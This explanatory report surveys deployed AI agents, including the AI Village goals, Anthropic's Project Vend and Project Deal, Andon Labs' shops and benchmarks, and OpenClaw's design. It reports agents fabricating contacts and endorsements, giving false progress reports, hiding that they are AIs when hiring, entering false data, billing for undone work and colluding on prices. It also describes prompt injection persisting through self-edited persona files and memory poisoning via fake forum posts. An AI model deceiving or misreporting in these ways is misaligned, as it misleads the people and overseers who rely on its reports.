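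After every 40 actions, the harness prompts the agent to add anything worth keeping to its memory file, then clears the rest. When the file gets too long, the agent rewrites it in a shorter form. Binksmith, who co-created the Village, says agents sometimes lose important facts this way. For example, an agent may delete the note that it has a Twitter account and never post there again.

The organisers usually set a new goal every week or few weeks. The table below draws on Tekofsky's review of 2025, her later posts and AI Digest's timeline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the timeline's summaries.

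| Goal | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raise money for charity | April–May 2025 | $1,984 |
| Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person | May–June 2025 | 23 people in a San Francisco park |
| Run the most profitable merchandise store | June–July 2025 | About $200 in sales; the winning store made $126 profit |
| Run an experiment on human subjects | September 2025 | 39 of the 126 responses sought, and no control condition |
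| Reduce global poverty | October 2025 | A website that checks eligibility for benefits; the one charity that replied declined it |
| Create a popular daily puzzle | November 2025 | A copy of the New York Times game Connections |
| Write a Substack newsletter | Late 2025 | 98 subscribers in a week for the most popular one |
| Play a chess tournament | Late 2025 | Checkmates only by agents that used a chess program to choose their moves |
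| Raise money for charity again | Spring 2026 | $510 |

### How much people helped

In the first months, anyone watching could write in the agents' chat. Viewers helped agents that were stuck, gave them random tasks and sometimes trolled them. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes viewers asking for Wordle games, a four-day itinerary for Warsaw and an OnlyFans page while the agents were supposed to be raising money.

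The agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up the donation page, ran a Twitter account, sent out a press release and answered questions from the public. The post *AI agents raised $2,000 for EA charities* calculates that each agent raised $8.27 an hour, and suggests that running the agents probably cost more than they raised. The main donors were people watching the experiment, who may have given because an AI was asking, so the total is weak evidence of how much the agents could raise from people who had never heard of them.

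The agents organised the park event, but volunteers also helped by doing what software can't do in person. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, the agents wrote an interactive story called "Resonance", made the slides, website and sign-up form, and recruited a host. Schiavo, in *PRIMARY HOPE*, recalls seeing a tweet about the event on 17 June, the day before it took place, and offering to help. Pizza arrived while the agents were still working out how to order it, which suggests somebody else had bought it.

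The organisers closed the chat to viewers in the summer of 2025, once they thought the agents could manage alone. Tekofsky lists the merchandise sales among achievements made with the chat closed, but also says that the organisers closed it midway through that goal. Binksmith says that viewers could write until August, after the merchandise contest had ended. According to the timeline, trolls fooled agents in the same contest with stories about surging squirrel stocks. The $200 in sales is therefore poor evidence of what the agents could do unaided. The Substack newsletters came months later and are better evidence, although many of the subscribers were probably already following the Village.

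*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) lists the human role in the Village as "setup-only". This understates the human role, slightly for the later goals and more for the early ones. In June 2026 the organisers still sent one to four steering messages in a typical week, besides the one announcing the goal. They also paid about $10,000 a month for models and computers. But the agents ran for 20 hours a week, so even with these messages they made nearly all the decisions themselves.

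### Websites built to stop bots, and work done twice

The Village agents constantly ran into the defences that many websites use against automated users. Reddit suspended o1 for being a bot while it was collecting the approval it needed from other users to post about the fundraiser. The Claude agents would not tick boxes labelled "I am not a robot". CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to block software, delayed recruitment for the human-subjects experiment. Twitter suspended Gemini 2.5 Pro after it accidentally tweeted its password while looking for technical support.

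Agents would overcome only some of these problems by getting better at clicking. An agent with a Google account can register with a service, but the service can still refuse software as a customer. The two Claudes that left the box unticked could presumably have ticked it, but that would have been a false statement.

The agents also got in each other's way. During the first fundraiser, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to create a donation page while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was creating one. Several agents tracked the same donations separately, and GPT-4.1 wrote long documents that nobody used. *The best lack all conviction*, an outsider's account of a day in the Village in late 2025, found that Claude models confused themselves with one another. If the chat recorded that "Claude" had done something, another Claude model might mistake it for its own work.

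In a few trials the organisers gave a Village goal to a single agent, which usually did about as well as the whole group. This may be partly because the Village mixed strong and weak models, and a weak agent can waste a strong one's time. The organisers later put the best model from each leading company in one chat room and the rest in another.

### Invented contacts and false reports

The false claim that wasted the most time in 2025 came from OpenAI's o3, which told the other agents that there was a list of 93 people to invite to the park event. The other agents believed it, and each spent more than eight hours on the list, which nobody could find. o3 also told the group that it had a phone and could call venues.

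In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky traces some of o3's fabrications to a habit of filling gaps with placeholders. When it got stuck setting up a Twitter account, it made up an account name and password so it could continue. When it later shortened its memory, it could drop the note that these were made up and keep them as if they were facts. Tekofsky's team checked the other agents' records and found that none did this nearly as often.

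In the emails about poverty, an error grew as it passed between agents. The Claude agents were trying to get charities to use the benefits checker they had built. Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, sent polite rejections to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet inferred from the reply that somebody had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it. Opus had correctly interpreted its own reply as a rejection, but copied Sonnet's claim into the same memory file. After dozens more emails, Opus was writing that Heifer was deploying the tool globally.

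Over two weeks of work on the poverty and puzzle goals, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained false claims, and only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had invented most of the addresses. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven accurate emails. GPT-5 also sent seven, some of which contained the false endorsement.

It is hard to say whether any of this was lying. When Tekofsky's post about the emails appeared in November 2025, the team had found no case in which an agent had stated an intention to deceive in its written reasoning. The team later went through 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent said it would fabricate something and then did so, for example by reporting an action it had never taken. The count is small, but it excludes claims like the Heifer endorsement, which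 would mislead a charity deciding whether to adopt the tool even though nothing in the agent's reasoning marked the claim as false.

Agents also gave the organisers false reports. Claude Opus 4 claimed to have finished more than 50 tests in a benchmark the agents had designed, but had done only a fraction of them. In a contest to complete online games, Opus 4.1 reported that it was winning at mahjong when, according to Tekofsky, it had not matched a single pair of tiles. In the official timeline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 credited Opus 4.1 with finishing a game of mahjong, apparently because of the false report. During the human-subjects experiment, the organisers had to step in because the agents were misleading participants about payment and ethics board approval.

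### The email to Rob Pike

At Christmas 2025 the organisers told the agents to do "random acts of kindness". Claude Opus 4.5 chose to thank famous programmers. The third programmer it wrote to on Christmas Day was Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go and also UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text on the internet.

Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed the agent's steps from the Village's public records. The agent found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of one of his code contributions on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. It opened Gmail and typed the address, but its computer session ended before it could write anything else. It added a subject line in the second session and six paragraphs of praise in the third. In the fourth, it pressed "Send" and checked that the sent folder had gone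 from 58 messages to 59. All this took about six minutes.

The agent did this more competently than the agents of early 2025 would have. It used a real address, kept track of an unfinished task across four sessions, and verified the result. In the message, it praised Pike for showing that the best solutions often come from removing complexity, and it stated that the message came from an AI system.

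He wrote on the social network Bluesky, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." He attacked the AI industry for its waste, for its effect on society, and for having its "vile machines" thank him for striving for simpler software. Other recipients that day included Guido van Rossum, who created the Python programming language, and The Carpentries, a non-profit that teaches research computing.

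Willison sympathised with Pike and thought the organisers had learned the wrong lesson from the 300 emails in the autumn. Their post had focused on the false claims, but he objected to software emailing strangers without a person reviewing the messages. The email to Pike supports his view, because it caused offence without any obvious factual mistake. Willison also criticised the signature, "Claude Opus 4.5", which led some people to blame Anthropic, although the company had only supplied the model. Sage owned the agents and had set their goal.

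Binksmith replied that the organisers had now told the agents, in their prompts and in the chat, to stop sending unsolicited emails, and should probably have done so during the poverty goal. He thought the emails had wasted little time, but acknowledged that people had reacted more negatively than his team expected. Willison at first thought it would be better to cut off the agents' Google accounts, but then realised that an agent with a browser could register for free email elsewhere.

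By June 2026 the organisers had added an approval step. Before contacting a person or posting on a website meant for people, an agent must submit the recipient and the text, and the organisers approve the request only if they expect the message to be of substantial value to the recipient. Agents need no approval to reply to anyone who writes to them first or to contact other AI agents. The rule depends on the agents' cooperation, since nothing on their computers stops them from sending a message the organisers have rejected. It also gives them less autonomy in unsolicited contact with people, where their judgement had proved worst.

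### The Village in 2026

In spring 2026 the organisers repeated the charity fundraiser with newer models, running them for a similar number of hours. The agents produced several websites, a quiz and a promotional video, but raised only $510, about a quarter of the first total. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes the drop mainly to a smaller human audience, since viewers could no longer join the chat and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty.

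The agents also did most of their promotion on social networks for AI agents, where they had spent the previous week and where most readers had no money to give. On ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Kozobarich describes what appears to be the same fundraiser, for Doctors Without Borders, and adds that the agents had rules against contacting people cold and put more effort into proving that the donation link was genuine than into finding donors. The restrictions that followed the Pike episode probably reduced the amount raised, so the lower total is not evidence that the models had got worse.

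By then, newer models had overcome several weaknesses seen in early 2025. o3 had abandoned its goals for months to work on spreadsheets, but GPT-5.2 stayed on task. Gemini 2.5 Pro had published a plea for help from a "trapped AI" when it was only misclicking, while Gemini 3 Pro kept working through similar setbacks. Claude Opus 4.5 worked about twice as fast as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, finishing 15 games in the chess tournament while the older model finished 8. The Village runs only one copy of each model, with its own accumulated memory, so small differences between models mean little. But these improvements are large, and they fit the rise in benchmark scores.

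Agents still did busywork, and GPT-5.4 found a new kind, repeatedly searching the Village's history to see what the others were doing. Agents' memories also continued to distort what they had learned. Gemini 3.1 noticed that agents on one site were repeating themselves, and sensibly made a list of discussions to avoid. When it later shortened its memory, it turned the list into a warning that reading those discussions would cause "context collapse within the simulation".

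The agents also could not reliably judge when to believe people. In one 2026 goal they built a computer game together while secretly chosen saboteurs tried to slip references to eggs into the code. The group voted out an agent called Claude Code after it malfunctioned. The next day an organiser explained that the fault had been a genuine technical problem. The agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand, and one recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

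## Agents put in charge of shops and deals, 2025–2026

When the AI Village opened in April 2025, another agent was already running a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Unlike the Village's agents, whose goals kept changing, it had one business to keep going, and the shop's profit or loss was easier to judge than the value of a newsletter or a website.

### Project Vend, phase one

Anthropic set up the shop with Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI systems behave, and called the experiment Project Vend. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for paying. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to Anthropic, Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. It could search the web for products and keep notes on things like its cash balance, because the shop's full history would not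 fit in its context window.

Claudius used an email tool to request physical work, and Andon Labs employees came to the office to restock the fridge. The tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs also played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. The customers were real, but phase one is a poor test of how the model would have handled outside suppliers.

Claudius was good at finding unusual products, such as a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, and it refused orders for sensitive items, but it was bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, Claudius promised only to keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and continued after a customer pointed this out. For a time it told people to pay into an account it had made up.

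Claudius lost the most money on tungsten cubes. An employee asked for one as a joke, and others did the same. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, bought a lot of them, and sold them for less than it paid.

Customers also talked Claudius into offering discount codes and giving away some items, including a cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off. When one of them pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed and said it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. That would explain the discounts and the free cube, but not the Irn-Bru decision, because the helpful choice there was also profitable.

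On 31 March 2025 Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but nobody by that name worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

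When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting, also invented, in which security said someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave its customers this explanation and resumed running the shop.

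Anthropic does not know what set off the episode. The experimenters had misled Claudius about some things, such as by telling it that it was using email when it was using Slack, and this may have contributed. The company concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business, but thought better tools and models could fix most of the failures.

### Phase two

The second phase tested that prediction, but it combined several changes. The table below lists the main ones that Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes.

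| Change | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5 | No separate estimate of their effect |
| Customer records, and an inventory that showed what each item had cost | Intended to prevent sales at a loss |
| A rule to research price and delivery time before quoting | Higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic ones |
| A second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but three times the refunds and twice the store credits |
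| A third agent, Clothius, for custom merchandise | A decent profit on many products |
| A second machine in San Francisco, and machines in New York and London | Sales in three cities |

Claudius's results improved, and weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared later in the phase. Anthropic ranks the research rule among the most effective changes and calls this a rediscovery of bureaucracy. That may well be right, but it is the judgement of people who watched the shop, and the profit figures don't separate the rule's effect from the effects of the other changes. Sonnet 4.5 might have checked its prices without the rule, or the old model might have done nearly as well with the new inventory.

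Anthropic's employees had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have raised profits even with the same agent. Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made it much easier to profit from engraved tungsten cubes. To find out which change helped, the experimenters would have had to hold the others constant, for example by running the old and new models at the same time with identical tools and similar customers.

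The appointment of Seymour Cash, an AI agent, as chief executive is the clearest example of a change that looked better than it was. Anthropic suspects that the business made money in spite of Seymour. Discounts fell, but a refund gives up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gives up only part of it. Seymour turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, so Seymour shared the blind spots it was supposed to correct in Claudius. Some nights the two drifted into long exchanges about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic wrote firmer prompts.

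Clothius did better, which Anthropic attributes partly to a clear division of labour. Clothius handled T-shirts, hats and stress balls, so Claudius could concentrate on food and drink.

The agents were still easy to fool. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both Claudius and Seymour were ready to sign until another employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. When somebody reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the witness as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the organisers had to reinstate Seymour.

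Anthropic also lent the system to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. The agent had become better at dealing with customers who acted in good faith, but according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt.

The shop still relied heavily on people, who delivered goods, stocked shelves and rescued the agents from situations like the ones above. Anthropic also withheld a payment interface from Claudius so that it would always check with a human before buying anything.

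### Could a person do better?

At a Fortune conference in June 2026, Lukas Petersson, co-founder and chief executive of Andon Labs, said that the vending machine had done so well after six months that it had become "a bit boring". He added that, a year on, he didn't think humans could do much better. He also estimated that agents were about two years away from running something like Walmart (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

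Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. One agent had sold credits at its happy-hour price, in effect borrowing from customers on terrible terms. In December 2025, around the time Petersson said the business had become boring, Anthropic described how much human support the business needed and joked that it could not yet reliably profit from its most popular items.

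The machine may have improved a lot in the following six months, but Petersson's claim is hard to check because he gave Fortune no profit figure for that period and no comparison with a machine run by a person.

Fortune's own test is a small piece of evidence against it. About 25 editors and reporters asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy items for the conference. Vendo refused requests for firearms and wasn't fooled by a forged letter on hotel stationery. But it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and ordered everything in a rush the night before. The goods arrived just in time. Petersson acknowledged that the agent struggled with many requests at once.

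### A year of simulated trading

Andon Labs also tests models on a simulated vending machine business. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs the business for a simulated year, and its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five attempts. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182, Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937 and GPT-5.6 Sol with $9,619.

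These are good results for keeping a business going over millions of tokens, but much higher ones are possible. When Andon Labs introduced the benchmark, it estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. Although that figure is an estimate, it makes Petersson's remark look optimistic even for the simplest of businesses.

In the simulation, every model faces the same conditions and five attempts reduce the effect of luck, whereas Project Vend was a single shop whose rules kept changing. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent's tasks include handling inventory, pricing, daily fees and negotiations with suppliers, and the second version added adversarial suppliers and delays. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a variant in which three models ran rival machines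 and could email one another under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate their prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon undercut it.

A simulated year mainly leaves out other people. A program supplies the demand, so the agent doesn't need to attract customers. Nobody has to carry the crates, turn up for a shift or explain that an order makes no sense. The programmers also have to think of each difficulty in advance, and few would have included an employee who wants to trade onion futures.

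ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* notes that models can become aware that they are in a simulation, and their behaviour may then be a poor guide to what they would do with real money. Andon Labs has responded by building simulations from copies of its real businesses. These should be more convincing and still allow repeated runs.

### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop on Union Street in San Francisco, managed by an agent called Luna (unrelated to the virtual pop idol of the same name). The company signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and managed the shop through email, a phone line and security cameras. It designed the brand, commissioned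 a mural, and chose the stock, prices and opening hours.

Luna also recruited two full-time workers. It posted the job listings, interviewed candidates by phone and decided whom to hire. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Luna chose not to tell some candidates that it was an AI when it judged that disclosing this would hurt its chances of hiring them. Andon Labs is the workers' formal employer and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on the agent alone.

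Within two weeks of the opening, Luna had made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. It predicted a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU this was unlikely (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). A New York Times reporter found empty front windows, no sign outside, no price tags, many candles, and several books on the dangers and promise of AI (*What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?*, The Star, 2026).

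The founders were right about the forecast. By mid-August the shop had made sales but no profit. In September an SFGATE reporter quoted by Slashdot saw on the shop's monitors that the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000. Revenue was well below the cost of running the model. Some of the $40,000 presumably paid for stock and fitting out, so not all of it was a trading loss, but the shop was far from supporting itself.

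The same reporter was the only customer in the shop on a sunny weekday afternoon and wanted a can of Olipop, a brand of soda. The clerk, Felix, was not allowed to sell it, because customers had to ask Luna by telephone. Luna replied that it didn't stock lollipops. The sale went through once they had cleared up the misunderstanding. A human cashier would have been quicker, so the arrangement mainly served the experiment.

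It is harder to tell how much of the shop Luna runs. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, describes the agent making dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and taking broken tools and strategic doubts to "the Board". Its examples are an order for tinned seafood, art sold on consignment and changes to the staff rota. The post responds to a request for logs that would separate the agent's decisions from people's, but an agent's own description is weak evidence, particularly after the false reports in the Village.

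Felix described the shop differently to IEEE Spectrum. In Slashdot's excerpt, he said he more or less ran it himself alongside "an AI that has a checklist". Luna tracks deliveries and writes to vendors. It also repeatedly asks staff to remove an electrical cover in the floor, which it mistakes for a stray coaster. Felix sometimes ignores its requests to check the back room because he doesn't want to leave the shop unattended. He still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

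The shop first dismissed a worker in August 2026, after the worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Headlines described this as an AI firing a human, but Stan's account shows that people played a large part. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and had only issued warnings and arranged training. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended parting ways, and company staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

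Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs. The shop is marketing, but the company has also reported embarrassing details that a pure advertisement would have left out. A more serious objection is that nobody is running a shop with a human manager and the same budget and lease for comparison. Many boutiques lose money in their first year, so the losses alone don't show that Luna is a worse manager than a person. The coaster and the forgotten policy are better evidence of that.

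### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs' second venue, a café in Stockholm, has an agent manager called Mona. In its first week of ordering, Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its stranger purchases on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame", according to the company's post, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

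The eggs would have been a reasonable purchase for most cafés, but this one had no stove. The baristas caught Mona's mistake because they were there in the café. A simulation would reveal it only if somebody had thought to model the missing stove.

Mona managed some things that earlier agents might have failed at. Lichtenberg reports that the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. But ZenML says that Google's Gemini lost $6,000 running the café before Andon Labs replaced it with a GPT model. The change of model did not solve the café's most basic problem, a lack of customers. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, November 2026) found that most days brought fewer than ten purchases.

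### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

At the end of November 2026, Andon Labs let three of the newest models choose their own businesses for its *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 and a bank account for each business. The agents could not contact strangers to find customers, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to sell something a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

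All 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 in total, before counting the cost of running the models. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales. Four of those were for Rescheck Desk, which prepared energy-code reports for building permits and brought in $316. Fable also sold same-day funeral programmes, which brought in $338 from two customers but lost $503, largely because it spent heavily on advertising. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its adverts bought something, compared with around 4% for a typical business run by people.

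Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. It spent little, asked for human help 21 times despite a rule against it, and interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Neon needed less help but twice entered false birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do. An agent can rank well on three-day profit by barely trading, so Fable's sales are the more encouraging result, despite its larger losses.

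In Bottleneck Labs' test, *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models earned no revenue in 72 hours, although one billed strangers for thousands of dollars of work it had never done. Three days is very little time to build a business, and a human founder might well have lost money too.

### Project Deal

In December 2025 Anthropic gave every buyer and seller in a market an agent, so the agents did not have to attract buyers as a shopkeeping agent does. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the week-long market, which was for 69 employees in San Francisco who wanted to sell their belongings and perhaps buy some of their colleagues'.

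Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they might buy, their prices and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The answers became the agent's instructions, and each agent had $100 to spend. Software then picked agents at random in a Slack channel, and each agent picked could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents negotiated in ordinary language and could not consult their owners. Afterwards, the participants met and exchanged the goods.

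In the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service. The participants were volunteers at an AI company and had received money to spend, so the general public would probably be less keen.

Anthropic secretly ran the market four times. In two runs, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Random assignment makes this better evidence than anything in Project Vend, because only the model changed systematically.

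Participants with Opus completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku. Anthropic also compared prices for 161 items that sold in at least two of the runs. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, or about 13% and 12% of the $20.05 mean price. In one case, the same buyer bought the same seller's broken folding bike for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

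People represented by Haiku did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was even, and people represented by Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of the Opus run and 11 those of the Haiku run. With so few people, that split could easily be due to chance, but the study can't rule out a modest preference for the better agent. Participants could also compare the results of all four runs, whereas in a real market the owner of the bike would see only the $38 deal.

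Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. Agents did follow instructions about style. One spent the week talking like a cowboy down on his luck, as its owner had requested, including while bargaining over the folding bike.

The agents also invented details about their owners' lives. One explained its late reply about a day out with a colleague's dog by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Another bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. It had judged his taste correctly, but the rules did not let it check with him first.

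## OpenClaw and Moltbook, agents that run all day, from November 2025

Anthropic and Andon Labs set up their shopkeeping agents themselves and stepped in when things went wrong. OpenClaw, the free harness that Shapira and colleagues used in their laboratory test, came out in November 2025 and let individuals run an agent around the clock on their own computers. By early February 2026, Moltbook, a forum meant only for such agents, reported more than 1.5 million members.

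### The program and its files

OpenClaw's core is a program called the gateway, which runs continuously on the owner's computer or a rented server. OpenClaw doesn't include a language model, so the owner connects the gateway to one, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, and to a messaging app, such as WhatsApp or Telegram. When the owner sends a message from their phone, the gateway passes it to the model, runs any tools the model requests, and sends the answer back in the same chat.

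Because the model retains nothing between sessions, the gateway loads a set of plain text files at the start of each one. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, describe the main files:

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| SOUL.md | The agent's persona, including its values and tone |
| IDENTITY.md | Details about the agent |
| AGENTS.md | Working rules, such as when to ask permission |
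| USER.md | Facts about the owner |
| TOOLS.md | Notes on the tools |
| MEMORY.md and daily notes | Long-term memory and a log for each day |
| HEARTBEAT.md | What to check at each timed wake-up |

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reprints the default versions of two OpenClaw files, SOUL.md and AGENTS.md. SOUL.md opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone", and encourages the agent to have opinions. AGENTS.md lets the agent read files and search the web freely, but requires it to ask before sending emails, posting in public or doing anything else that leaves the machine. Owners can rewrite both files and add "skills", which are folders of instructions for particular jobs.

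### One heartbeat

OpenClaw can start work without a message from its owner in two ways. A scheduled task runs at an exact time, such as nine every Monday morning. A heartbeat wakes the agent at regular intervals to check several things at once. OpenClaw's manual page *Heartbeat* gives a default interval of 30 minutes, or an hour with some Anthropic logins.

Suppose the agent that booked the library room runs on OpenClaw. Its HEARTBEAT.md lists two jobs: checking for urgent email every half-hour and looking at the calendar every two hours. When the timer goes off at 2.30 p.m., the gateway checks whether the owner has set quiet hours, whether another task is running and whether either job is due. If neither is due, it skips the heartbeat without calling the model, so it costs nothing.

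When the email check is due, the gateway sends the model a standard message with instructions to follow HEARTBEAT.md, leave old tasks from earlier chats alone, and reply with a set code word if nothing needs attention. The model sends a request to read the inbox, and the gateway returns the new messages. If they are all newsletters, the model replies with the code word. The gateway discards that reply, so the owner sees nothing.

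But this time the librarian has written to say that the projector is broken. The model could send a reply with the email tool. Under the default AGENTS.md it should ask the owner first, but that rule is only text in the prompt, which a model can fail to follow. If the agent alerts the owner, the alert may not reach the owner's phone, because by default the gateway doesn't forward heartbeat replies to any messaging app. The agent can still record the problem in its daily notes for a later session to use.

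By default, each heartbeat also includes the owner's conversation with the agent so far. OpenClaw estimates that this can use about 100,000 tokens per run, or 4.8 million a day at the default interval. Starting each heartbeat as a fresh session cuts that to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens per run, but the agent then can't see what the owner said earlier.

### Agents that edit their own instructions

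An OpenClaw agent can also change the files that guide it. The default AGENTS.md encourages it to write down lessons and to revise the rules after a mistake. The default SOUL.md even allows the agent to change its persona, as long as it tells the owner. An owner who dislikes long replies can say so once, and the agent can save that preference for every later session.

It also makes mistakes and attacks last longer. A hidden instruction on a web page normally affects one conversation, but if it gets the agent to add a line to SOUL.md, that line goes into the prompt of every later session, alongside the owner's instructions. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, a philosophical study of agents on Moltbook, notes that an attacker can use this method to steer any agent with permission to edit the file. Personas can also drift without an attacker, so Wilson and colleagues did not give their own agents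 that permission.

Even an ordinary false claim can end up in an agent's memory. Zhang and colleagues built a private copy of Moltbook, added misleading posts about software security, finance and academic references, and had OpenClaw agents read them during heartbeats. The posts misled agents in up to 61% of tests within the same session. Agents saved the false claims to long-term memory up to 91% of the time, and the claims affected their behaviour in a new session up to 76% of the time. Agents were influenced most by apparent agreement among other users.

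These are the highest rates the team found, rather than averages, and they apply to a version from January 2026. The problem is still serious because the owner never sees the original post, and the agent may later present the post's claim as established knowledge. In February a developer proposed removing uneventful heartbeats from the conversation record, but the team points out that heartbeats and the owner's chat would still share one session.

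### From hobby project to foundation

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot and spreading fast. After trademark complaints from Anthropic, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later, because he had never liked the sound of Moltbot. By 2 March the project had 247,000 stars on GitHub. Stars are a good measure of interest, but people can star a project without running it.

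The program's wide access to its owner's computer made it attractive and dangerous. One of its maintainers warned that people who couldn't use a command line should not run it. A computer science student let his agent explore websites for agents, and in February he discovered that it had created a profile for him on a dating site and was screening possible matches. He had not asked for this, and said the profile didn't represent him properly.

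On 14 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. In March the Chinese government restricted OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, while several local governments offered support to businesses building on it. In February Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus, but by May the company was testing its own desktop version internally.

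Version 2.0 came out on 30 August. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists changes to installation, memory, automation, security and collaboration. The new version was easier to set up, but it still didn't isolate untrusted code by default, and it stored passwords unencrypted. These weaknesses matter more as the software reaches people who wouldn't know to change the settings.

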